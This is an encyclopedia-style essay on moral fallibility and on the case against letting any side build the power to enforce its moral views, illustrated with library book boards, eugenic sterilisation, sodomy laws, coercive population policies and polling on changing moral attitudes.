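# Moral Fallibility and the Case Against Giving Any Side the Power to Enforce Its Moral Views

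## The argument and its terms

Moral fallibility is the fact that a sincere and confident moral judgement can be wrong. Some political thinkers conclude from this that no party, church or movement should have the power to make everyone else live by its morality. Another reason for this conclusion is that power changes hands, so whatever one side builds to enforce its morality may one day serve its opponents. The subject is part of political philosophy and overlaps with the theory of toleration. It comes up wherever governments ban books, punish blasphemy or regulate private life.

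The idea is an old one. Pierre Bayle and John Locke used a form of it against religious persecution in the seventeenth century, and John Stuart Mill rested much of *On Liberty* (1859) on the fallibility of opinion. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People have often been confident of moral views that were wrong.
2. Nobody can tell from the inside that their own present views are exempt.
3. A power to enforce moral views outlasts the people who build it, and may pass to their opponents.
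4. Enforcing a moral error does more harm than leaving a moral truth unenforced.

Therefore nobody should give any side the power to enforce its moral views.

All four premises can be disputed. The conclusion is also stronger than it may look, because it concerns a standing power rather than a single decision and covers every side, including whichever one is right.

### The book board

Imagine a town with one public library, where two factions, Hill and River, alternate in control of the council. Hill's voters sincerely think it immoral to put frank books about sex in front of children, and River's voters sincerely think it immoral to stock novels that demean minorities. While Hill is in office, it creates a board, whose members the council appoints, with the power to remove any book that most of them judge immoral. Four years later River wins the election and takes over the board, along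 with its procedures and the town's habit of complying with it.

Some real places come close to this. In Huntington Beach, California, staunch conservatives took over the city government and voted in late 2023 for a board of parents and guardians to remove sexually inappropriate children's books from the public libraries, as the Los Angeles news outlet LAist reported. An ordinance of April 2024 allowed the board up to 21 members. Instead of waiting to inherit the board, its opponents gathered signatures for a ballot measure, and voters repealed it in June 2025. New University's *Huntington Beach passes measures for its public libraries* (2025) reported a count of 58.38% in favour. LAist later found city policy that still echoed the board's powers and contradicted the voters' new rules, after which the city announced a review.

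In Garfield County, Colorado, the county commissioners appoint the library trustees, so control of the commission brings influence over the libraries' books. In November 2026 they reappointed one trustee and chose one newcomer. *New Garfield County library trustees split on book restrictions* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the choice could affect how the libraries handle challenges to books, although the board's policies had not changed so far.

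### Error and transfer

The four premises contain two separate arguments. According to the error argument, a side should not enforce its moral views because they may be wrong. According to the transfer argument, a side should not build the power to enforce its views, even if they are right, because its opponents may come to hold that power.

The error argument will not do much to persuade a Hill councillor who is certain that frank books about sex harm children, because it works only on people who admit some doubt. The transfer argument does not require doubt. Even if Hill is right about every book on its list, River will one day hold the board and remove books that Hill thinks the town should keep. Milton and Rose Friedman wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), in a passage reproduced by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2024), that "those who control the power today may not tomorrow". They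 added that what one person regards as good another may regard as harm, and that people of good will tend to lead the drive to centralise power and are the first to regret it.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes came close to stating both arguments in a 1919 dissent. In *Abrams v. United States*, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the convictions of a group sentenced to twenty years for publishing two leaflets against American intervention in revolutionary Russia. Holmes wrote that persecution for opinions is "perfectly logical" for people who have no doubt of their "premises" or their "power". Doubt of one's premises is the error argument, which Holmes developed by remarking that "time has upset many fighting faiths". Doubt of one's power is close to the transfer argument but probably not the same. Holmes may have meant only that a persecutor might lack the strength to succeed,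 and he wrote nothing in the dissent about the power passing to others.

A little arithmetic makes the difference plain, and also shows how much weight premise 4 carries. Let G be the good that comes of enforcing a true moral view and H the harm that comes of enforcing a false one, and count leaving people alone as zero. If a side's chance of being right is p, the expected value of enforcing is

p × G − (1 − p) × H,

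which is positive only when p is greater than H / (G + H). If an enforced error does three times as much harm as an enforced truth does good, the side must have better than a 75% chance of being right. A Hill councillor who feels 90% sure clears that bar easily. So the greater harm of error is not enough, by itself, to stop a confident side. The error argument also needs premise 2, that a feeling of being 90% sure is poor evidence of a 90% chance of being right. If people who feel that sure about moral questions of this kind are right only six times in ten, the sum comes out negative.

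In the transfer argument, p is 1, meaning that Hill is certainly right, and q is the share of the time that Hill holds the board. River holds it the rest of the time and, in Hill's view, enforces errors. The board is therefore worth q × G − (1 − q) × H to Hill. This is the same formula as before, with q in place of p. If the factions hold the board for equal time, Hill loses by building it whenever H is larger than G, however good its judgement of books.

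That calculation rests on the unstated assumption that River would have no board unless Hill built one. If River would create its own on its first day in office, Hill gains nothing by holding back and loses its own turn. The conservatives of Huntington Beach, for example, voted to create their board rather than inheriting one. The strength of the transfer argument therefore depends on how much one side's creating a power leads to the other side's using it, a factual question whose answer will differ from one kind of power to another. Taking over an existing board with staff and legal authority is easier than creating a new one, but in a small town perhaps not by much.

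### Fallibilism without scepticism or relativism

The argument would fail if nobody knew right from wrong, though people often mistake it for the claim that nobody does.

Fallibilism is the thesis that no belief has conclusive support, so any belief may be wrong. The term comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, almost all contemporary epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accept the thesis. Most of them do not accept scepticism, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines in its simplest form as the view that "we fail to know anything". A fallible belief could be false but need not be. A fallibilist can have good reasons for a belief, hold it firmly and be right.

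Moral relativism is another, separate doctrine. It holds that values are relative to a culture or context, so a culture can be wrong only by its own standards.

The argument fails under either scepticism or relativism. If we know nothing, we do not know that enforced errors do more harm than unenforced truths, or that toleration is worth having. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* also makes this objection to sceptical defences of toleration. A relativist cannot accept even premise 1. If burning heretics was right by the standards of the time, and there are no other standards, then the people who burned them made no moral mistake, and there is no record of past moral error to cite. A fallibilist has neither problem. The Hill councillor can believe that frank books are bad for children, give reasons for that view in the local newspaper, and still vote against the board.

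Fallibilism is too weak to carry the error argument alone. It applies to nearly everything, including the sums in the town's accounts, and nobody suggests that the town should stop collecting taxes because its treasurer is fallible. The error argument adds the claim that people have often been wrong about morality and could not feel that they were wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia's article on fallibilism distinguishes between a doubt that someone has reason to hold and a doubt that someone actually feels. A person can have reason to doubt without feeling any doubt, as in the article's example of a brutal tyrant who dies with a sincerely clear conscience. A saint has a clear conscience too, so it cannot be used to distinguish the saint from the tyrant.

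The transfer argument does not need even fallibilism. It would hold for an infallible faction, provided that the faction could lose an election.

### Enforcement, persuasion and toleration

Enforcement here means making others comply with a moral view by law, by penalty or by loss of position. Persuasion means getting them to agree. Nothing in the argument counts against persuasion. A Hill voter who writes a scathing review of a book, or refuses to let their child borrow it, has not enforced a moral view on the rest of the town.

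The line between the two is not sharp. Negative reactions range from condemnation through avoidance to violence, and the Internet Encyclopedia's article on toleration describes this range as vague. The philosopher Cohen (2013) argues in *Toleration* that making an action more difficult is already interfering with it. Some early modern writers, by contrast, thought a state could tolerate a religious group while taxing it more heavily than others. On Cohen's view, a board that moves a novel to a locked cabinet has interfered with its readers, though less than a board that throws the novel out. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit recently drew the line higher. It held that a Texas library's removal of books did not amount to banning them, since patrons could still buy them from a bookstore or online, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal in Library Book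 Removal Case* (2025) explains. The removal may make little difference to a reader who can afford the books, but a teenager without money would notice it.

Law is only one means of enforcement. Patty Hector directed the public library in Saline County, Arkansas, and spoke out against efforts to remove books from its children's section. After the library board declined to dismiss Hector, the Quorum Court, the county's legislature, passed an ordinance transferring authority to the county's chief executive, Matthew Brumley, who dismissed Hector in October 2023. The ACLU of Arkansas (2026), whose lawyers sued on Hector's behalf, announced a settlement of $225,000 in damages and $50,000 in legal fees. No law forbade Hector's opinion, but the penalty was losing the post, which also put pressure on everyone else in the library who might have spoken up. The people who wanted the dismissal got it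 by going around the library board instead of persuading it.

Public shaming is harder to classify. One person's harsh criticism is an attempt at persuasion, but a campaign to get someone fired is enforcement by private individuals. No office carries the power to shame, so River cannot inherit it as it inherits the board. But where people are customarily fired for their moral opinions, a change of majority can change who gets fired, so the transfer argument also applies, loosely, to social penalties.

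Toleration means leaving alone something one judges wrong and could act against. Leaving it alone without judging it wrong is indifference or approval. Philosophers disagree about how much power toleration requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article requires that the tolerant party be able to suppress what it objects to, since otherwise its restraint is mere weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* allows that a powerless minority may be tolerant if it holds that it would not suppress others even if it had the power. What a group would do with power matters a good deal to the transfer argument, because Hill needs to know what River would do with the board.

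Pluralism here means an arrangement in which people with conflicting moral views live side by side, each following their own. Toleration is something people practise, and a town can have pluralism with little toleration, for instance when neither faction is strong enough to impose its views on the other.

### What makes a view one side's

Laws against murder enforce a moral view, but almost nobody thinks the danger of moral error is a reason to repeal them. The argument therefore works only if "one side's moral views" means something narrower than "moral views".

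Party membership is the simplest marker of a side, but it is too narrow. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New York school board that had taken nine books, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, out of its school libraries. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, thought few people would doubt that a Democratic board would violate the Constitution if it removed every book by or in favour of Republicans. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the First Amendment Bar Public Schools from Removing School Library Books* recounts that four other justices rejected Brennan's broader rule against removing books out of dislike for their ideas, but they too would have barred purely partisan removals. The ninth took no position. The actual board was not so plainly partisan. One member, named Ahrens, described it as "my duty to apply my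 conservative principles" and believed that the community shared them. Hill and River would both recognise themselves in that, and the argument is much more about this sort of sincere conviction than about party spite.

Using harm as the marker doesn't settle the dispute over books, because each side's moral view comes with its own account of harm. Mill's rule that only the prevention of harm to others justifies coercion would allow laws against murder, which has a victim. A novel on a shelf seems to have no victim, but Hill says the books harm children, and River says that demeaning novels harm minorities.

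A third proposal concerns the reasons people give for using force. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position, descended from Bayle, on which ethical or religious reasons cannot justify force if others can reasonably reject them. A law against murder passes this test because people of every faith and faction have reasons to want it, including would-be murderers, who don't want to be killed themselves. Banning a book because "our scripture condemns it" fails. The word "reasonably" is needed because any group could otherwise turn a law into one side's view just by objecting to it. But somebody then has to judge which objections are reasonable, and that judge is as fallible as anyone else.

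A rougher test for the book board, which avoids some of this, is whether the rule would survive a change of government. On this test, a view belongs to one side if its enforcement depends on which side is in office. The murder law stays the same whether Hill or River holds the council, but the list of removed books changes. The courts have left a good deal of room for such lists. The Fifth Circuit treated a library's choice of books as the government's own speech, to which the free speech clause does not apply, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The American Library Association protested in *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) that this would restrict the freedom to read in public libraries across Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. However, a River council in Texas may rely on the doctrine as freely as a Hill one.

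Someone may object that "no side may enforce its morality" is itself a moral view, and that the people who hold it are a side. Cohen accepts much of this. Every regime tolerates some things and forbids others according to its principles, and a liberal regime that stops its enemies from ending toleration is enforcing its own principles. One reply is that the rule, unlike Hill's list of books, binds the people who propose it. That is a real difference, but it does not make the rule neutral, and a believer who thinks souls are at stake has no reason to see it as neutral.

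The change-of-government test also misses cases where rivals agree. If Hill and River both think some practice is wicked, the ban on it will survive every election. The transfer argument does not apply, because no opponent of the ban is waiting to take over. The error argument still applies, because agreement between rivals makes a moral view safer to enforce in one respect but does not make it true.

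## Moral convictions that were enforced and later abandoned

In 1919, Justice Holmes observed that time had upset many fighting faiths. Eight years later he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), which let Virginia sterilise a young woman against her will. The law was based on eugenics, the programme of improving the human stock by controlling who has children, which has since been abandoned too. Premise 1 of the argument, that people have often been confident of moral views that were wrong, rests on cases like this. The cases need to come from more than one political camp, because a list of one's opponents' mistakes shows only that they are fallible.

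### Eugenic sterilisation in the United States and Sweden

Carrie Buck lived in a state institution, the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded. Virginia claimed that she, her mother and her infant daughter were all feeble-minded and that the condition ran in families. On 2 May 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilise Buck and the law behind it (Encyclopedia Virginia, *Buck v. Bell*). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes justified the decision in openly moral terms, writing that it was "better for all the world" to stop the "manifestly unfit" from having children than to execute their offspring for crime or let them starve (DNA Learning Center, *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (3)*). He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

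Seven justices joined Holmes. Pierce Butler dissented alone and gave no reasons, as the political scientist Walter Berns (1953) noted. Eugenicists, whose support came largely from educated reformers who trusted the science of their day, hailed Holmes as a new Prometheus. According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, thirty-one states eventually ran programmes that sterilised almost 70,000 people. About 20,000 of them were in California, a leading state of the Progressive movement, and North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. The Court has never formally overruled *Buck*, but the states let their programmes lapse one by one, and Virginia's governor apologised in 2002, seventy-five years after the decision.

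The Social Democrats ran Sweden's sterilisation programme for most of its life, according to *Sweden continued eugenics policy until 1976* (1999), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which is further to the left. The first law took effect in 1935, and in 1941 parliament widened it to cover antisocial behaviour. BioEdge (2025) reports 235 operations in 1935, 800 in 1941 and about 2,000 a year from the late 1940s into the 1950s. It quotes the historian Maija Runcis as saying that Swedes regarded sterilisation as the scientific way to clean society of the feeble-minded. The first file Runcis opened in the government archives was about a 13-year-old girl whom the authorities sterilised after her pastor complained that she paid too little attention in confirmation classes.

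A special commission found that some 63,000 people in Sweden, mainly women, had undergone sterilisation, according to the European Disability Forum's *Sweden's legislation on forced sterilisation*. Some of them wanted the operation. From 1941 the law required it to be voluntary, but the vice chairman of Sweden's compensation board acknowledged in Deseret News' *Sweden pays sterilization victims* (1999) that many people had not consented. Some institutions made the operation a condition of release, which satisfied the law on paper.

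Parliament replaced the old rules in 1975 with an act based on self-determination, but public condemnation did not come until 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba published a series of articles on the sterilisations in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent* (Armstrong, 1997) reported that Margot Wallström, the minister of health and social affairs, called the practice barbaric and promised an inquiry into why it had continued after the world learned of similar policies in Nazi Germany. According to the Eugenics Archive, the state had paid 175,000 kronor each to almost 1,600 people by 2002.

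### Homosexual acts as crimes

Unlike the sterilisation laws, the laws against sex between men were centuries old, and most people in Britain and the United States regarded them as plain decency. Parliament made sodomy a capital crime in 1533 and kept the death penalty for it until 1861. An 1885 act added the vaguer offence of gross indecency, of which a court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing in 1952. At the end of 1954, prisons in England and Wales held more than a thousand men for homosexual offences. When Parliament debated pardons in 2016, the peer John Sharkey put the number of men ever convicted at about 65,000.

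In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts in private between consenting men over 21. One member, the former Scottish prosecutor James Adair, dissented. The committee held that there must remain a sphere of private morality and immorality that is "not the law's business", without asking anyone to approve of homosexuality. The Archbishop of Canterbury, who thought homosexual acts sinful, agreed. Governments did not act on the recommendation for ten years, until Parliament enacted it for England and Wales in 1967. Scotland followed in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982.

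In the United States, Illinois was the first state to drop its sodomy law, in 1961. The Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law in 1986 by five votes to four, and Justice Lewis Powell, who had cast the deciding vote, admitted after retiring that his vote was probably a mistake. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court reversed itself and struck down the sodomy laws that remained in thirteen states. The states had seldom prosecuted consenting adults for private conduct, but the laws gave employers and family courts a reason to treat gay people as criminals. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, acknowledged that many people condemned homosexual conduct on deep religious and ethical grounds, but he wrote that the issue was whether a majority could use the criminal law "to enforce these views on the whole society".

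In both countries, enforcement ended while much of the public still held the moral view behind it. Gallup's first survey on the question, in 2001, found that only 40% of Americans considered same-sex relations morally acceptable.

### Births by quota in India and China

Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in June 1975, and from April 1976 it set sterilisation quotas for India's states, with the aim of ending poverty. The campaign lasted ten months. Rebecca Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, describes it as a technocratic fix based on an established belief that economic development required population control. The World Bank had been helping to fund the programme since 1972.

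Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, describe how officials met sterilisation quotas. Officers who hit their targets won gold medals. States withheld pay and promotion from employees, including teachers, who neither underwent the operation nor brought in enough other people. Households needed a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care. The government argued that family planning was consistent with every religion, so nobody could claim a religious exemption.

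These incentives produced far more operations than planned. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), the Indian Ministry of Home Affairs' answer to a parliamentary question, gives the figures of the Shah Commission, which later investigated the period. The government's target for 1976–77 was 4.26 million sterilisations, but the states reported 8.13 million, up from 2.62 million the year before. Delhi reached nearly five times its target. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

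Open dissent was dangerous because the government was holding its opponents without trial. Police fired on people who resisted sterilisation, killing more than 50 in Muzaffarnagar, according to Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation*. Gandhi then called an election for March 1977 and lost heavily. Sterilisations fell to about 500,000 the following year. Ravi Gulhati, in the World Bank staff paper *India's Population Policy*, judged that the family planning programme had suffered a major setback. Singh and Vincent found no evidence that the coercion reduced fertility, but they found that murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33% in the districts with the steepest rise in sterilisations, relative to other districts. These increases lasted for decades, though some of the increase in rapes may reflect more reporting.

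China's government enforced a one-child policy for 35 years. In 1980 the Communist Party called on its members to have only one child, and officials soon extended the rule to most urban families, with exceptions mainly in the countryside. They enforced it with fines, dismissals and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. Doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations in 1983. The demographer Liang Zhongtang argued against the policy from the start, and the government let one county in Shanxi province try a two-child rule. Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist who documented forced abortions in Shandong, went to prison in 2006 for more than four years.

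In the late 1950s the Chinese Communist Party denounced Ma Yinchu, the president of Peking University, for recommending that China limit its births. Officials later punished families for having more than one child, then relaxed the limit when the working-age population began to shrink. Couples could have two children from 2016 and three from 2021. In 2025 the government introduced a yearly payment of 3,600 yuan for each child under three, and in January 2026 it began charging sales tax on contraceptives.

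### Foster children in West Berlin

In the late 1960s many young West Germans blamed their parents' obedience under Hitler on a repressive upbringing. Helmut Kentler, later a professor of social education at Hannover, taught that children are sexual beings and that freeing them from strict morality would help make Germany democratic. His books sold well and he was a popular expert on radio and television, according to DW's *The dark legacy of sexual liberation in Germany* (2020). From 1969 he arranged for homeless boys in Berlin to live with paedophile men. *Berlin authorities placed children with pedophiles* (Goldenberg, 2020) reports that Kentler argued such men would make especially loving foster parents.

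The city's youth welfare offices went along with this. According to the Berlin Senate's *Das nicht endende „Kentler-Experiment“* (2025), some of the men already had convictions for sexual contact with minors. Ten boys passed through a single foster home between 1973 and 2003, and two of them have described years of abuse there. The total number of boys affected is unknown, partly because the records are incomplete.

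In an official report of 1988, Kentler wrote proudly of having won the backing of the responsible officials. In reports published in 2020 and 2024, University of Hildesheim researchers reconstructed a nationwide network of academics, welfare workers and officials. According to Kleinau's summary in *Wie weiter mit der Aufarbeitung?* (2024), they explain that it went unchallenged for so long because the people involved had the support of universities and the Protestant church, and nobody listened to the victims. Some colleagues knew of abuse and raised no objection. By the time Berlin commissioned its inquiries, Kentler was dead and the limitation period for prosecution had run out. The city has promised compensation.

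This case fits premise 1 less neatly than the others, partly because it is doubtful how much of it was conviction. Several members of the network committed abuse themselves and may have used the theory only as a cover. German criminal law also forbade sex with children throughout, so no majority ever held the view that Kentler's circle acted on. But the officials who approved the placements did not obviously gain from them and seem to have believed the theory. Although they did not impose it on the public by law, they had legal custody of boys who could not refuse, which gave them more power over those boys than most laws give a government over adults.

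### How opinion moves

These reversals took between ten months and several centuries. Surveys show how one kind of conviction changed in more detail. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and White people, in 1958, 4% approved. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval was 20% in 1968, the year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans, and first passed half in 1997, thirty years after the law stopped enforcing the majority's view.

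A society's view can change because individuals change their minds, or because people with the old view die and younger people with a different one take their place. Gallup's age figures suggest that many individuals changed their minds about interracial marriage. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved of it, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those aged 50 or over. Everyone who was 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, and so belonged to one of those groups. By 2021, 91% of them approved, far more than in any group thirty years earlier. Deaths alone can hardly account for that, so many of the survivors must have changed their minds, or at least what they were willing to tell a pollster.

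For most attitudes, though, lasting change in adults seems to be rare. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, took 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which put them to the same American adults three times over four years. If people revise their views and keep the revisions, someone's third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If people have settled views and merely waver when asked, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. The two sociologists estimated

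third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer),

where α is a constant, β measures how consistent people are, and φ measures how much extra weight the more recent answer carries. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and a φ near 1 means lasting revision. Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and on 75 of the questions there was no evidence of lasting revision at all.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again the third time. But 147 did, so about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

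Gay rights was the exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting revision, during years when leaders of both parties were publicly changing their position. Opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way in this period, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones. The method can miss some revision, because if everybody moves in the same direction at once, α absorbs the shift and φ does not register it. Small changes can also accumulate, since one point every two years, always in the same direction, adds up to 15 points in thirty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six longer-running panels, and its results were consistent with both early imprinting and later change. The safest reading is probably that most adults keep most of their moral views, but that a large public shift on one issue can still change many adults' views on it.

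Public opinion can also reverse. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who call same-sex relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022 and has since fallen to 62%. Most of the fall is among Republicans, whose acceptance dropped from 56% to 35% in four years. Generational replacement cannot explain the decline, because it is too slow and should raise acceptance. Gallup (2026) found 81% acceptance among people aged 18 to 34 and 48% among those 55 and over. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage also fell, from 70% to 58% over the same four years, according to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026).

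A majority of Republicans accepted same-sex relations in 2022, and a majority now call them wrong. At least one of those majorities was mistaken, though polling cannot show which. Either way, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral views steadily improve. Likewise, in the older cases, later generations' rejection of a view is a reason to re-examine it, but it does not prove that the view was wrong.

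### Errors of fact and errors of value

A defender of moral confidence might answer that these people were wrong about science, not morality. Virginia's case for sterilisation relied on the claim, quoted in DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (1)*, that heredity "plays an important part in the transmission of insanity". The facts of the case were also wrong. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Carrie Buck's daughter, the third of Holmes's "three generations of imbeciles", had made her school's honour roll.

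One way to separate factual errors from moral ones is to ask whether the policy would have been acceptable if the enforcers had been right about the facts. Even if feeble-mindedness did pass reliably from mother to child, most people today would still say that the state may not sterilize a healthy woman to avoid the cost of her descendants. So eugenics also contained a moral error, which better genetics would not have corrected. Kentler's theory does worse on this test. Even if the men had been affectionate, it would have been wrong for the city to hand over boys who were in no position to consent.

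The population campaigns are less clear examples of an abandoned conviction. Someone could believe that a government may limit family size for the common good and still condemn India's programme because it killed people and apparently failed to reduce births. China's government still holds that belief, and it raised its limit to three children without renouncing its authority to set one. It had changed its estimate of how many children the country needs, and circumstances had changed too, so its leaders could claim to have been right both times.

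If the criminal laws against homosexual acts rested on a mistake, it was, by contrast, mainly one of value. Their defenders did make factual claims, for instance that homosexuality was a disease and that tolerating it would weaken the nation, but the Wolfenden committee examined such claims and found little to support them. Many people, however, condemned homosexual acts on grounds that no factual finding would have undermined, and some still do. Of these cases, this is also the one that people today are most likely to dispute.

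Errors of fact are easier to correct in principle, which gives some reassurance to a side that wants to enforce views based on good evidence. In practice, the enforcers did little to look for evidence. A government convinced that a policy is right has less reason to find out whether it works. Indian officials counted operations and gave medals for them. The Berlin youth offices could have asked the boys about their experience but, according to the Hildesheim researchers, did not.

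### What a fair count would require

The cases in this section were chosen because they ended badly, and a list that leaves out the successes can make failure look more common than it is. Many confident moral convictions have lasted. Nearly every society has condemned murder and theft among its own members. Some contested reforms have lasted too. The British governor-general banned widow-burning in Bengal in 1829, and although orthodox Hindus petitioned against the ban, few Indians today would bring the practice back. Parliament restricted the factory work of young children in 1833 over the protests of mill owners who thought the law an outrage against liberty. China's new republic banned foot-binding in 1912. These reformers were as sure of themselves as Holmes was, and they also used the law. Compulsory vaccination, which Holmes thought justified forced sterilization, has kept wide support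 for more than a century, while forced sterilization has not. Prohibition, which Americans wrote into their constitution in 1919 and removed in 1933, belongs with the failures.

Anyone making a fair count would have to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. One could take every law that a legislature passed on avowedly moral grounds in a given year and follow what happened to each. Virginia in 1924 would be an instructive choice, because the legislature passed both the sterilisation law that Holmes upheld and an act tightening the ban on interracial marriage in that session. The same statute book would also contain moral laws that nobody has ever wanted to repeal. The count would need evidence of how confident the supporters were at the time, enough elapsed time for mistakes to come to light, and a standard of error other than present opinion, which the Gallup figures show to be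 unreliable. It should also include cases where a state declined to enforce a moral truth and people suffered for it, such as the decades in which children worked in the mills before Parliament acted.

People can disagree even about what counts as one conviction. "Murder is wrong" could be one conviction or a hundred, depending on whether one counts the principle or the statutes. Such choices could make the record of confident moral judgement look excellent or terrible.

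Without such a count, the cases cannot show how likely a side that feels sure is to be right, a figure the error argument requires. The argument also depends on how much harm an enforced error does, and the cases do give some evidence of that. In India, the harm included several million operations, many of them forced, in less than a year. Premise 1 would be safer if it read "sometimes, and with great harm" instead of "often".

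There is reason to think the error rate is higher on contested moral questions, which are the ones that matter here. The long-lived consensus against murder is not evidence that one side's contested views are reliable, because the sides agree about murder. Two sides of a contested question are often equally sure of contradictory views, so at least one side must be wrong. If the sides are about the same size, no more than about half the people who feel certain can be right.

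## What past errors imply about present convictions

The philosopher Evan Williams finds the historical record alarming even without a fair count of confident moral judgements. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives two arguments for believing that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are unknowingly committing some enormous wrong.

Williams defines a moral catastrophe as large-scale wrongdoing that is closer in seriousness to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them. Responsibility for it reaches well beyond a few rulers. Sincerity does not excuse it, and Williams holds that even if some Nazis honestly believed they were improving the human condition, they were still doing something terrible, whether their underlying mistake was about facts or about values.

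### The inductive argument

Williams challenges readers to name one society other than their own that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, start needless wars, or routinely torture prisoners. Many of the people who did these things were proud of them. The Romans thought themselves civilised for giving up human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Hundreds of generations have believed their values were right. People today have much the same grounds for believing this, so today's values probably contain grave errors too.

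Williams allows that some generation may eventually get every moral question right. But that generation's parents would probably have got nearly all of them right, whereas Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) says the easiest premise to resist is that the present resembles the past, but it rejects doing so as arrogant. People now have elections, newspapers and universities that the Romans lacked, but Virginia, California and Sweden also had these when they sterilised people. They are a closer comparison than Rome, though there are fewer such cases.

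A more serious limitation is that Williams's argument counts the societies that have erred, while the error argument depends on what share of convictions are false. Suppose a society holds a thousand moral convictions, of which 999 are true and one is catastrophically false. Williams would count it as having a blind spot, like all the others. So even if every society has almost certainly made a grave moral error, almost any conviction picked at random could still be right. A Hill councillor who wants to enforce one view, that frank books harm children, has only a weak reason to doubt it just because every society has been badly wrong about something.

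### Fifteen questions at once

Williams's disjunctive argument does not depend on history. A society can be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, what people owe each other, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, how to punish, how much to help strangers and what to do for future generations. On some of these questions, either answer could be a serious mistake. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, and pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, American culture has persuaded about a million women a year to accept the burdens of unplanned motherhood for no good reason.

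Now suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of fifteen such questions, that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, the chance that current practice is acceptable on all fifteen is

0.95 × 0.95 × … (fifteen times) = 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

That leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. The result depends heavily on the confidence assumed for each question. At 99%, the chance of being right on all fifteen is 86%, and at 90% it is only 21%. Nobody can check whether 95% is right, but Williams thinks that it is generous and that a full list would have many more than fifteen items.

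The multiplication is valid only if the questions are independent, meaning that being wrong about one doesn't change the chance of being wrong about another. Williams considers one exception, errors that exclude each other. A society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, so the chance that it has made one of these errors is higher than if they were independent. But the effect is tiny. If fourteen of the fifteen errors form seven opposite pairs, the chance of avoiding all fifteen is 0.9⁷ × 0.95, or about 45%.

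Dependence in the other direction matters much more. People tend to get their moral views in bundles, from a religion, a theory or an upbringing, and a flaw in the source will affect many views at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone's way of thinking about morality is sound. If it is sound, each answer is 99% likely to be right, and if it is not, each is only 59% likely to be right. Each answer is still 95% likely to be right overall, but the chance of getting all fifteen right rises to 77%.

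| How the fifteen possible errors are related | Chance that all fifteen answers are right |
|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 25% |
| Seven pairs of opposites, otherwise independent | 45% |
| Independent | 46% |
| Most come from one unsound way of thinking | 77% |
| All occur together or not at all | 95% |

Every row has the same average, three quarters of an error per society. When errors share a source, most societies make none and a few make many. In the 77% case, the person whose way of thinking is unsound gets about six of the fifteen questions wrong. So Williams's 46% is probably too low an estimate of the chance of being wholly right. But if a side whose views all come from one source is wrong at all, it is likely to be wrong about much of its programme.

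### Does moral progress weaken the argument?

If each generation corrects some of its parents' mistakes, people today should make fewer than their ancestors did, and the average error rate across history will overstate today's. The philosopher Michael Huemer sees the decline of slavery, genocidal war and judicial torture as a sign of collective progress towards objectively correct values. But 200 Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), which recounts Huemer's view, adds that if people are still getting better, they probably still have room to improve.

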